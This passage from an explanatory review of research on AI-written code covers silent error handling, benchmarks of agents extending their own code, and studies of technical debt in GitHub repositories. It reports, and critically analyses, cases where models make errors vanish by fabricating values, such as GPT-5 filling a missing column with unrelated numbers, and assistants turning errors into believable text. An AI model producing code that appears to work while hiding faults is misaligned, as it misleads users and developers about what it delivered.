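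- It makes up a value. A limit of 500 looks real, so a customer who has paid for 50,000 megabytes might have uploads refused, and nobody looking at the data could tell why.
- It sets no timeout, and the `requests` library by default waits indefinitely. If the accounts service accepts the connection but never answers, no exception occurs and the upload simply hangs.
- It never retries. Many network faults last only a second or two, so a second attempt would often get the real limit. Without one, every brief fault produces the made-up limit.

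A test in which the accounts service works will pass. So will a test in which the service is down, if it checks only that the importer keeps running. A safer version is shorter:

```python
def storage_limit(customer):
    reply = requests.get(f"{ACCOUNTS}/{customer}/limit", timeout=5)
    reply.raise_for_status()
    return reply.json()["megabytes"]
```

A failure now stops the import with an error that points to the cause, and the calling code can decide whether to try again. Stopping isn't always best. If a profile picture fails to load, a grey silhouette is a good substitute because everyone can see it isn't the real picture. Retries can also do harm, for example by charging a customer twice if the first payment went through but the confirmation got lost.

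### The Twiss test and larger studies

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, published a small test of this behaviour in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He wrote a short Python program that loads a table and tries to add 1 to a column, `index_value`, that the table doesn't have. He gave the resulting error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, mostly variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and told them to fix the error and return only code. No code can restore missing data, so a good answer would be to refuse or to help the user find the problem. Twiss ran each model ten times and judged the answers himself.

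Twiss rated all ten of GPT-4's answers as useful. In nine of ten attempts, GPT-4.1 listed the table's existing columns so that the user could spot the mismatch. GPT-5 removed the error every time by adding 1 to each row's position in the table. The program then ran normally but filled the new column with numbers unrelated to the missing data. Twiss reported a similar tendency in newer Claude models.

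The test clearly shows models fabricating a value, but it is weak evidence that models are getting worse. It involved one bug and ninety answers from ChatGPT models, and the instruction to return only code discouraged an explanation, which would have been the most helpful reply. The column's name also makes the mistake more likely, because Python's usual table library calls row labels the "index". A missing column called `income` might have produced different answers. GPT-5 is also well over a year old. Twiss suspected that companies had trained models on whether users accepted their code, which would favour code that runs without errors. That is plausible, since Cursor does train on users' reactions, but his test can't confirm it.

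Larger studies mostly measure something other than silent failures. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 errors in code from seven models, but they are compilation and runtime errors, which a programmer normally notices. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) examines models' attempts to add missing error checks to existing code. In one failed attempt, the model put the check for a failed web request in the right place but used names that didn't exist in the project, so the code didn't compile, which a programmer would also notice. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts silent failures, confirming 170 in 1,030 runs of agents repairing code, but its tasks come from datasets focused on security.

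*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows a personal assistant built on language models and in daily use. The system had 4,286 unit tests, yet Wu documented 22 incidents in eight weeks. Across these incidents, there were at least 28 times when an error never reached a person in a form they could act on. Swallowed errors were one cause. In the cases Wu considers most dangerous, a language model turned an error into fluent, believable text and sent it to the user. Those cases concern a model running inside a product, and the study has no comparison with human code, so it can't show whether agents write code that hides errors more often than programmers do.

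## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

The third premise in the case against AI-generated code is that its defects persist and accumulate. A benchmark made of separate tasks can't test this, because nobody builds on the results. So several research groups have run experiments in which later work starts from code written earlier by an agent or by a person with an AI assistant.

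An earlier change can make later work harder in two ways. It may leave code that works but is hard to change, like the product with four copies of the path-joining line, and that code needs reorganising. Or it may break something, so that a test of earlier behaviour already fails when the next task begins. Fixing this inherited test failure means finding and correcting a bug. Studies that count the two problems together make agents' code look harder to build on than it is.

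### Programs built in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models build 36 programs in stages, called checkpoints, of which there were 196 in all. One of the programs is a tool for searching source code, which at the first checkpoint only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

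At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own files from the previous checkpoint, but no memory of the earlier conversation. The specification covers what the program accepts and what it prints. The agent chooses the internal design and never sees the tests.

A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196), and no model solved every checkpoint of any program. Current models would probably do better.

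The score depends heavily on which tests count. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of new behaviour at 55 checkpoints (28.1%), but at 26 of those it failed at least one older test. Its score was 66.8% when counting only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows outright.

Across models, the score on those basic tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. These changes may reflect accumulating damage to the code, or later checkpoints may be harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't run the same checkpoints from clean code, so their solve rates can't distinguish between the two.

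### Structural erosion and verbosity

They also measured how untidy the code became. Their first measure uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple `if` adds 1. Every function *f* gets a "mass" that combines its complexity with its number of source lines (SLOC):

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

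Structural erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with CC} > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 15 and a length of 100 lines, and two functions that each have a complexity of 5 and a length of 25 lines. The first function's mass is 15 × √100 = 150, and the other two have a mass of 5 × √25 = 25 each. Only the first function is above the limit, so erosion is 150/200, or 0.75.

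The second measure is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code}}{\text{all lines}}$$

Verbosity is the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern or are duplicates. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as storing a value in a variable that the code uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once, so if 20 lines out of 100 match a wasteful pattern, 15 are duplicates and 5 are both, verbosity is 0.30.

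Erosion rose in 77% of the runs (one model working through one program) and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop. Seven options each had two almost identical branches, one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`, and the model never moved the shared logic into a helper function.

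For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The direction of the difference is believable, but its size is hard to interpret. For agents, a "step" adds a whole new feature to a small program, while for human repositories it is the change between two sampled commits in what may be a huge codebase. The rules for detecting wasteful patterns were based partly on code that agents wrote, so they probably catch agents' bad habits more reliably than people's. The standard prompt also included an instruction to implement the specification completely and the sentence "That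 is all you need to do", which doesn't encourage tidy code. Duplication can also be deliberate. The popular machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' code, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

Better instructions made the code tidier from the start. Orlanski and colleagues tested one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a plan before any coding. They say in the abstract that the prompts reduced initial verbosity and erosion by "up to a third". That is about right for verbosity, which fell by up to 34.8%, but too low for erosion, which fell by up to 62.3% according to the body of the paper. The list of bad habits cut GPT-5.5's average erosion over whole runs from 0.49 to 0.21.

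With either prompt, the code started out cleaner but usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, although GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits was an exception. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 checkpoints with the list instead of 29. Each setting was run only once, so some of that loss could be chance, but none of the three models solved more checkpoints with either prompt.

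### Whether untidiness makes the next step fail

Programs with high erosion are barely more likely to fail at the next checkpoint, which suggests that eroded code is not much harder to extend. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion has a correlation of −0.018 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.167 with its cost. The number of lines of code predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Duplicated code may therefore raise an agent's costs mainly because there is more of it to read, though longer programs also tend to come later in the sequence and to do more.

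An experiment from November 2026 reduced erosion directly. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer but small models on 35 of the same programs. After each change to the code, a control group got a general reminder to keep it readable and well tested. Another group got the same reminder plus a list of the functions with a complexity above 6 and the changed lines that no test had run.

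With the reminder alone, final erosion was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, so newer models still write eroded code. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded so strongly to the reminder that its erosion was only 0.05. With the lists, average erosion was at most 0.022 at every checkpoint.

The much tidier code didn't pass more of the hidden tests. The pooled difference was −1.7 percentage points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1), and a second statistical analysis found a small loss. Chapados and colleagues, who were testing their own tool, expect tidiness to help in larger code bases, which is possible but which they haven't yet shown.

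The erosion measure may be part of the problem. If an agent splits the function of complexity 15 into two functions of complexity 8, erosion drops from 0.75 to zero, although the program still has the same decision points. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into their callers, only 8–18% of the reduction in erosion remained for three of the four models. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the code has become simpler, though splitting a long function can still be worthwhile if the parts have clear names and separate tests.

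### The same task from two starting points

To find out whether an agent's code makes later work harder, researchers need to run the same task starting from different code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python repositories. An agent makes the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own. The request, the model and the hidden tests stay the same.

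Let *D* be 1 if the agent succeeds from the developers' code and 0 if it fails, and let *A* be the same for its own code. The cost of building on its own work is the average difference over all pairs:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } (A - D)$$

Pan and colleagues compared 1,996 pairs of runs from five coding systems, each tested with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first change in each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall drop. The drop grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

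The loss was larger when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. Agents met that standard on 33.6% of tasks from the developers' code and 19.6% from their own, a loss of 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then separated the tasks by whether the agent's own starting code passed the earlier tests:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
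| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes, and new task not already done | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

(The last two columns give the difference in percentage points, and a negative number means that the agent did worse from its own code.)

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing an earlier test. Agents starting from such code ended with every test passing only 1.9% of the time. This rate is low partly because passing every test required the agent to fix a fault that nobody had mentioned. But these agents also solved the new task itself less often, which that requirement doesn't explain.

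In one of the repositories, an agent's early mistake led to a later one. The first request was for a function that reads a list of code changes from a string. The developers wrapped the string so that the program could read it like a file. An agent running Claude Code with DeepSeek instead split the string into lines, which removed the line endings and made its code fail the hidden tests. The second request was to accept strings in another part of the program. The same agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused its line-splitting logic and failed again.

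The disadvantage disappeared when the starting code passed the earlier tests. After Pan and colleagues removed tasks that the earlier changes had already completed, and a few they couldn't evaluate, agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but that holds only under the stricter standard, which requires earlier tests to pass too. For the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

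These 619 tasks are also easier than the rest. Agents working from the developers' code met the stricter standard on 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the tasks where the agent's own code failed earlier tests. If awkward code matters mostly on hard tasks, this comparison could miss its effect. However, agents that succeeded from both starting points showed little sign of extra effort when working from their own code, using only about 3% more tokens (units of text) in the median case.

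The 68% is probably too high for a well-run project. Pan and colleagues hid the earlier tests from the agents, but a team would normally keep them in the repository, where an agent could run them before finishing. About a quarter of the inherited failures (26%) involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, so some of those tests may have required the names and signatures the developers chose, as in the `get_annotation` task from SWE-bench. Even when the failures consisted only of wrong results, agents solved the new task 4.4 points less often.

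### Twenty requests in a row

Results are similar with stronger models and longer sequences. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, without any feedback, on 280 chains of 20 requests built from the histories of 140 Python repositories. On average, the final code passed every test in 51% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 66.7%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 53.2%.

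Much of this loss comes from a small risk of failure repeated over many requests. Cuadron and Gupta put the failure rate at 3–6% per request, with no improvement as a chain goes on. If each request has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of getting through 20 without a failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That is close to the 39% of attempts in which no request failed and no working test ever broke. So an agent could fail most long chains even if its code never became harder to work with.

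To see whether the code becomes harder to work with, Cuadron and Gupta also ran the same requests from different starting points. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers'. The eleven models scored between 3.6 points worse and 0.8 points better on their own code. The difference was statistically clear for only three models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2), which scored 3 to 4 points lower on their own code.

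An unnoticed mistake did more damage. The next request then failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request starting from the developers' code. If the agent was told that verification had failed and repaired the mistake first, the next request failed no more often than on verified code. This suggests that the mistake itself causes most of the harm, rather than some other quality of the surrounding code. Without such a message, most mistakes remained, and agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the failed tests.

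### Passing code that still caused trouble

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. The researchers started with 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks. They deleted the bodies of the functions that each task would later change and had an agent write new ones. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests without already solving the later task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once on its own version and once on the original human code.

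Agents did worse on their own version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and equally well in one. The largest loss was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Losses averaged 8.2 points for refactoring and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

Patel and colleagues looked for the cause in the 405 cases with complete data where only one of the two attempts succeeded. Cyclomatic complexity and similar measures of the rewritten functions didn't predict which attempt succeeded. But when the agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. An agent might, for instance, return a default value where the original code raised an error, as `storage_limit` does when it can't reach the accounts service. No existing test covers the difference, so the code passes, and the difference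 then causes a problem in a later task.

This may explain some of the disagreement with SWE-Maintain. Code that passes its tests can still behave differently from the code it replaced, which is more like an undetected bug than untidy code. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because an AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference. Patel and colleagues also ran each combination once, with models that are now old (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5). Many of their tasks involved larger edits than the median of 17 changed lines in SWE-Maintain, which could give awkward code more chances to cause problems.

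SWE-Maintain also includes a case in which code that passed its tests led to failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library run on Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code that called `xrange` elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. This is ordinary technical debt, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the agent because the developers wrote the newer code to fit their own version.

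### People extending code by other people

In all these experiments, another agent session took over the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether people have trouble with code that somebody else wrote with AI help. The preregistered experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. The 39 people in the AI group mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or the Cursor editor, and 37 others worked without AI. In the second phase, 75 new people were each randomly assigned one of these solutions and extended it without AI. Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests were used in the second phase, so the experiment mostly tests whether working code was harder to change when it had been written with AI, and it provides little evidence about inherited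 failures.

| Second phase | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. At the median, people who received AI-assisted code finished 37 minutes sooner, but the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes sooner to 38 minutes later, so the results are compatible with either a large benefit or a delay of about a fifth. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in this phase and got 75, which is enough to reliably detect a large effect but not a moderate one.

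The time measurements were also rough. About half of the participants took breaks, and for most of them the researchers used the participants' own estimates instead of the recorded times. Two-thirds of those assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution, so anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing would be missing from the results. The code-quality score comes from CodeScene, a company that sells code analysis and employs the lead author, though the score showed no clear difference in either direction.

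People extending the AI-assisted code made overly complex functions worse more often (55% of solutions, against 31%), but they also removed such functions more often (20% against 9%). The overall quality scores were almost equal, and the extra complexity didn't come with a measurable delay.

Participants in the first phase were about 31% faster with AI by median time, but they weren't randomly assigned to use it. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. The person who submitted the code had usually steered the assistant and probably read much of what it wrote. Code that no person has read might be harder to take over.

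### Small programs and short sequences

The experiments agree more than their headlines suggest. Agents' code becomes messier as they extend it, at least by SlopCodeBench's measures, and agents do worse when earlier tests fail. But when the code passes, the measured disadvantage is small or absent in SWE-Maintain and BOBA, and only Patel and colleagues found large losses. Erosion barely predicts whether the next step will pass, so a rising erosion score is weak evidence that a project is becoming unmanageable.

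Pan and colleagues go further and advise teams to protect later work by keeping earlier tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. The advice about tests is well supported, but the advice against such reviews is premature, because the median repository in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python. An agent can read all of it before starting, and a person could read it in an afternoon. Four copies of a path-joining line are easy to find in a program that size, but much harder to find in a product with a million lines, where the copies may have different names and belong to different teams.

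The sequences are also short. SWE-Maintain has two later tasks per sequence, and SlopCodeBench has at most seven later checkpoints per program. In Fowler's example, cleaning up the code first saves time overall only from the third similar feature on, so an experiment with two later tasks could miss technical debt of that size. BOBA's chains are longer, but its 20 requests don't all depend on one another, and many of its repositories are small too.

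None of these experiments had people take over code that an agent wrote on its own. Patel and colleagues considered testing this but would have had to recruit many developers. A company would face this situation if its agents couldn't fix an urgent fault and an engineer had to work on code nobody on the team had read.

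## Debt found in real repositories after AI code is merged

Unlike those experiments, public repositories contain large programs, months of later changes, and people who have to work on code that an agent wrote. Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of AI-written changes on GitHub. The two studies that most carefully separated bug fixes from other later changes found that agents' code needed fixing roughly one and a half times as often as people's. However, fixes were rare in both groups, and two other studies found no general excess of fixes in agents' code.

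### Recognising AI code

Nobody can reliably tell who wrote a piece of code by reading it, so researchers look for traces that the tools leave behind:

- **Account names.** Devin and Google's agent Jules open pull requests from their own GitHub accounts.
- **Branch names.** OpenAI's Codex usually puts its changes on a branch (a parallel copy of the code) whose name starts with `codex/`.
- **Signatures.** Claude Code adds a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to its commits, but users can turn this off.
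- **Settings files.** A repository with a file called `.cursorrules` has had at least one developer who tried Cursor. The file doesn't show which commits Cursor wrote.

Signatures and account names rarely mislabel human work as AI-generated. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) checked 100 commits labelled as AI-generated by hand and confirmed the label for all 99 that were still online. But these markers miss much AI-generated code, because code that a developer pastes from a chat window or accepts from autocomplete looks like the developer's own.

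The "human" comparison group therefore contains an unknown amount of AI code. Suppose AI code needs four fixes per 100 changes and human code needs two. If half the changes labelled "human" were AI code, that group would need three fixes per 100, and the measured ratio would fall from 2 to 1.33. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, note that unlabelled AI code may hide a real difference in this way. The labels could also exaggerate the difference, because the labelled code may be the least supervised AI code. A developer who carefully reworks a model's suggestion commits it under their own name, while an agent that works alone leaves its signature.

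### Which flaws AI commits add, and how long they last

Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 commits by five assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars each. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. The researchers ran static analysers on every Python, JavaScript or TypeScript file that a commit changed, before and after the commit, excluding tests and other non-production files.

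Liu and colleagues then had to work out which warnings were new. Inserting ten lines at the top of a file moves every old warning down ten lines, so they paired warnings that had the same rule and message and were at the same or a nearby line. A warning found only in the newer version counted as introduced if it was on a line the commit had changed, and one found only in the older version counted as fixed. To see whether an introduced issue had survived, they analysed the latest version of the file and looked for a warning from the same rule in similar surrounding code.

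The commits introduced 484,366 issues, but 91% of them introduced none. The other 9% introduced an average of 17.5 each, so a small share of the commits accounts for the whole total. The issues fall into three groups:

| Type | Share of issues | Most common warning |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells (untidy or risky habits) | 89.3% | Catching every kind of exception |
| Correctness | 6.0% | Using a name that the code never defines |
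| Security | 4.7% | Building a file path from variable parts |

The `storage_limit` function, for example, catches every exception, and the document importer builds a path from variable parts. Warnings about paths built this way made up 38% of all the security issues. They mark a risky pattern but don't show that an attacker could reach the code.

Undefined names made up 82% of the correctness issues, and many of them should be easy to catch. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites, Devin's code in one function passed on a value called `cache` that didn't exist there, so every call to the function would crash. A test that ran the function would have caught the mistake. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days.

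Liu and colleagues could follow 464,900 issues, of which 22.7% were still present in the latest version. For instance, Devin added a web request without a timeout to a search tool in December 2024, and the request was still there when they checked. By contrast, the developers of ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, took only hours to replace code by Claude that silently ignored any failure to read a file.

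Issues more than nine months old survived at about the same rate (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that most of the issues that disappear do so early and that the rest tend to stay, although the two groups come from different periods and different versions of the tools.

The survival rate is approximate. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of 99 issues and found that 14% were false alarms and that the survival label was wrong in 15% of cases. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file, so not all of the 77% of issues that didn't survive were repaired.

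Liu and colleagues also report that the number of surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026. The number of AI commits was growing rapidly then, so the total would have risen even if developers cleaned up at a constant rate. The study has no human baseline, so it is impossible to tell whether 22.7% is high. The researchers deliberately left one out because they couldn't be sure that any large set of commits was free of AI code. They cite earlier research showing that code smells written by people can also last a long time.

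The word "debt" in the paper's title is a poor fit for code smells, the most common type of issue, because AI commits introduced 432,748 of them and removed 439,817. The counting rules may have slightly favored the AI commits. If a commit deletes a function, every warning inside it counts as fixed. But if a commit deletes an import that other lines need, the new errors on those lines don't count as introduced, because the lines themselves haven't changed. It seems fair to say that AI commits introduced about as many code smells as they removed. They did worse on the more serious types, introducing more correctness issues than they removed and about 1.5 times as many security issues.

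### Fixes after the merge, compared with people's code

Later fixes reflect the actual work that debt creates more closely than warnings do, and researchers can count them in human-written code too. However, deciding which changes count as fixes is difficult.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that fixed a bug within 30 days of an earlier merge and changed at least one of the same files. They found such fixes after 22.9% of the AI agents' merged pull requests. An AI judge, which they had checked against human annotators, then decided whether each later change repaired the earlier one. It confirmed a fix for only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests, so counting every later bug fix to the same files would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

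Xia and Miller tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded when a later commit changed or deleted each line, and whether that commit was a bug fix, a new feature, a refactoring or another type of change. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 new files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories.

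| Study | What it counts | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Kraishan | Merged pull requests with a revert within 90 days | 6.1–14.5% | 11.5% |
| Sawada and colleagues | Bug-fixing commits per new file over at least six months | 0.36 | 0.56 |

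(The 3.7% is lower than the 4.5% above because it covers only the months for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also had human pull requests.)

The first two studies found similar results, although they counted different things. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people within the same repositories (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller found that bug fixes changed agents' lines at 1.51 times the rate for people's lines (1.06 to 2.16). Both intervals are wide, so the true excess could be less than 10% or more than 100%. The absolute difference is small, at about 13 extra fixes for every 1,000 merged pull requests in the first month.

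Agents' lines changed at 1.11 times the rate of human lines overall, which wasn't a significant difference (interval 0.85 to 1.45). Compared with changes to human lines, more of the changes were bug fixes and fewer were routine work such as formatting and preparing releases.

Kraishan found a revert rate of 11.5% for people's pull requests, 6.1% for Codex's and 14.5% for Devin's, while the other three agents didn't differ significantly from people. But Kraishan identified reverts by searching for commits that have a revert-style message and touch the pull request's most-changed file. Some of those commits may have undone somebody else's work, which could explain why even the human rate is so high. The comparison also mixes projects. It includes 23,248 merged pull requests by agents, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, merged or not, came from repositories that also supplied human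 ones.

Kraishan also found a negligible difference between Claude Code and people in the number of follow-up commits per pull request. Dividing by length makes Claude Code's code look much more stable, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for people. This is because its pull requests were nearly ten times as long, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52. Three follow-up commits would give a score of 0.6 for a pull request of 495 lines and 5.8 for one of 52 lines.

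Sawada and colleagues' result is harder to explain away. Files written by agents had fewer bug fixes than files written by people, and about half as many changes of any kind in the first month. One possible reason is that the study covers only new files, while much of an agent's work is fitting changes into existing code. The researchers also had to leave out Codex because its commits carry the developer's name. Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study. Sawada and colleagues warn that a file with few changes isn't necessarily a good one. Developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand, or the product may hardly use it.

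Most of this evidence comes from fairly popular projects, although most agent activity is in less popular ones. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros et al., 2026) covers about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. Around 75% of those by Codex and Jules were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of those by people. Merged Codex pull requests took a median of half a minute to merge, so a merge in these repositories is weak evidence that anybody reviewed the code on GitHub.

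Popescu and colleagues then sampled 1,560 commits from each agent and from people and followed them for up to three weeks. Lines written by people survived slightly better. In random pairs of one human and one agent commit, the human commit kept a larger share of its lines 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit did. Agents' code also had more churn, but this measure counts newly added lines as well as rewritten ones, so a file that grows because its feature is popular looks as unstable as one that somebody keeps repairing.

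The observation periods are short for studying technical debt. Half of the confirmed fixes in the first 30 days came within a week, which is typical of ordinary bugs. A badly organised module might not cause trouble until somebody needs to extend it a year or more later. The two longest studies comparing agents with people, by Xia and Miller and by Sawada and colleagues, followed code for about 13 months at most.

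### Who does the fixing

Extra fixes might take a team very little work if the agent that made a mistake also repairs it, but studies differ on how much of the later work agents do. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed agents' code, and people opened 27.4%. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug-fixing changes to agents' lines.

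Some of this disagreement comes from what each study counts. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cover only confirmed fixes in the first month, when the person who gave the agent its task may still be using it. Sawada and colleagues cover every kind of change over six months or more, and most weren't bug fixes. They also count an agent that works under a developer's name as a person, so the 83% is probably too high. On the other hand, the record of who opened a pull request leaves out the time somebody usually has to spend noticing a fault, describing it to the agent and checking the result.

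Xia and Miller did find some sign of extra work for people. When agents' share of a repository's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of a month, the odds that a human commit in the next month was a correction were about 9% higher. This is only an association. A team in a hurry might use agents more and also make more mistakes of every kind.

Xia and Miller also found that projects which merged a larger share of pull requests without review had a higher "maintenance burden" from agents' code, by about 6% for every 10 percentage points. This is limited evidence for the value of review, because the burden includes every later change to a line, even one that adds a feature. The six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects. They write that weaker testing was also linked to a higher burden, but in their own estimate, projects that changed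 more test files had a higher burden, though not significantly so.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

Studies of individual commits can't show whether AI tools change a whole project, so *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 repositories that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. It dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor settings file.

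A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because most active projects grow and collect warnings over time anyway. The researchers used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group. If *A* is the average for adopters and *C* the average for the comparison group, then

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

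Suppose projects that adopt Cursor go from 1,000 warnings to 1,500, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,150. The estimated effect of adoption is 500 − 150, or 350 warnings. This estimate is correct only if, without Cursor, the adopters would have followed the same trend as the other projects.

Because the projects adopted Cursor in different months, He and colleagues used a more elaborate version. They predicted how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, based on projects that hadn't adopted it (or hadn't yet), and compared the prediction with what happened. The averages after adoption were:

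| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this increase disappeared after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained. Complexity here means SonarQube's measure of how hard code is to follow, summed over the whole project.

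Much of the increase in warnings seems to come from projects having more code, whether or not AI wrote it. In a second model, which tracked how each project's size and other measures affected one another from month to month, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings. Its effect on complexity fell to about 9% but remained statistically significant. So there is some evidence that Cursor made code more complex than the extra volume alone would explain, but the 41.6% figure overstates this effect.

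He and colleagues describe the warnings and complexity as major causes of the later slowdown. Their model predicts fewer new lines in projects with more complex code, but by its estimates, complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's gain in speed, and it increased by only 42%. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects continued to add more code in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings, which fits this explanation, although developers probably also edit settings in months when they are busier anyway.

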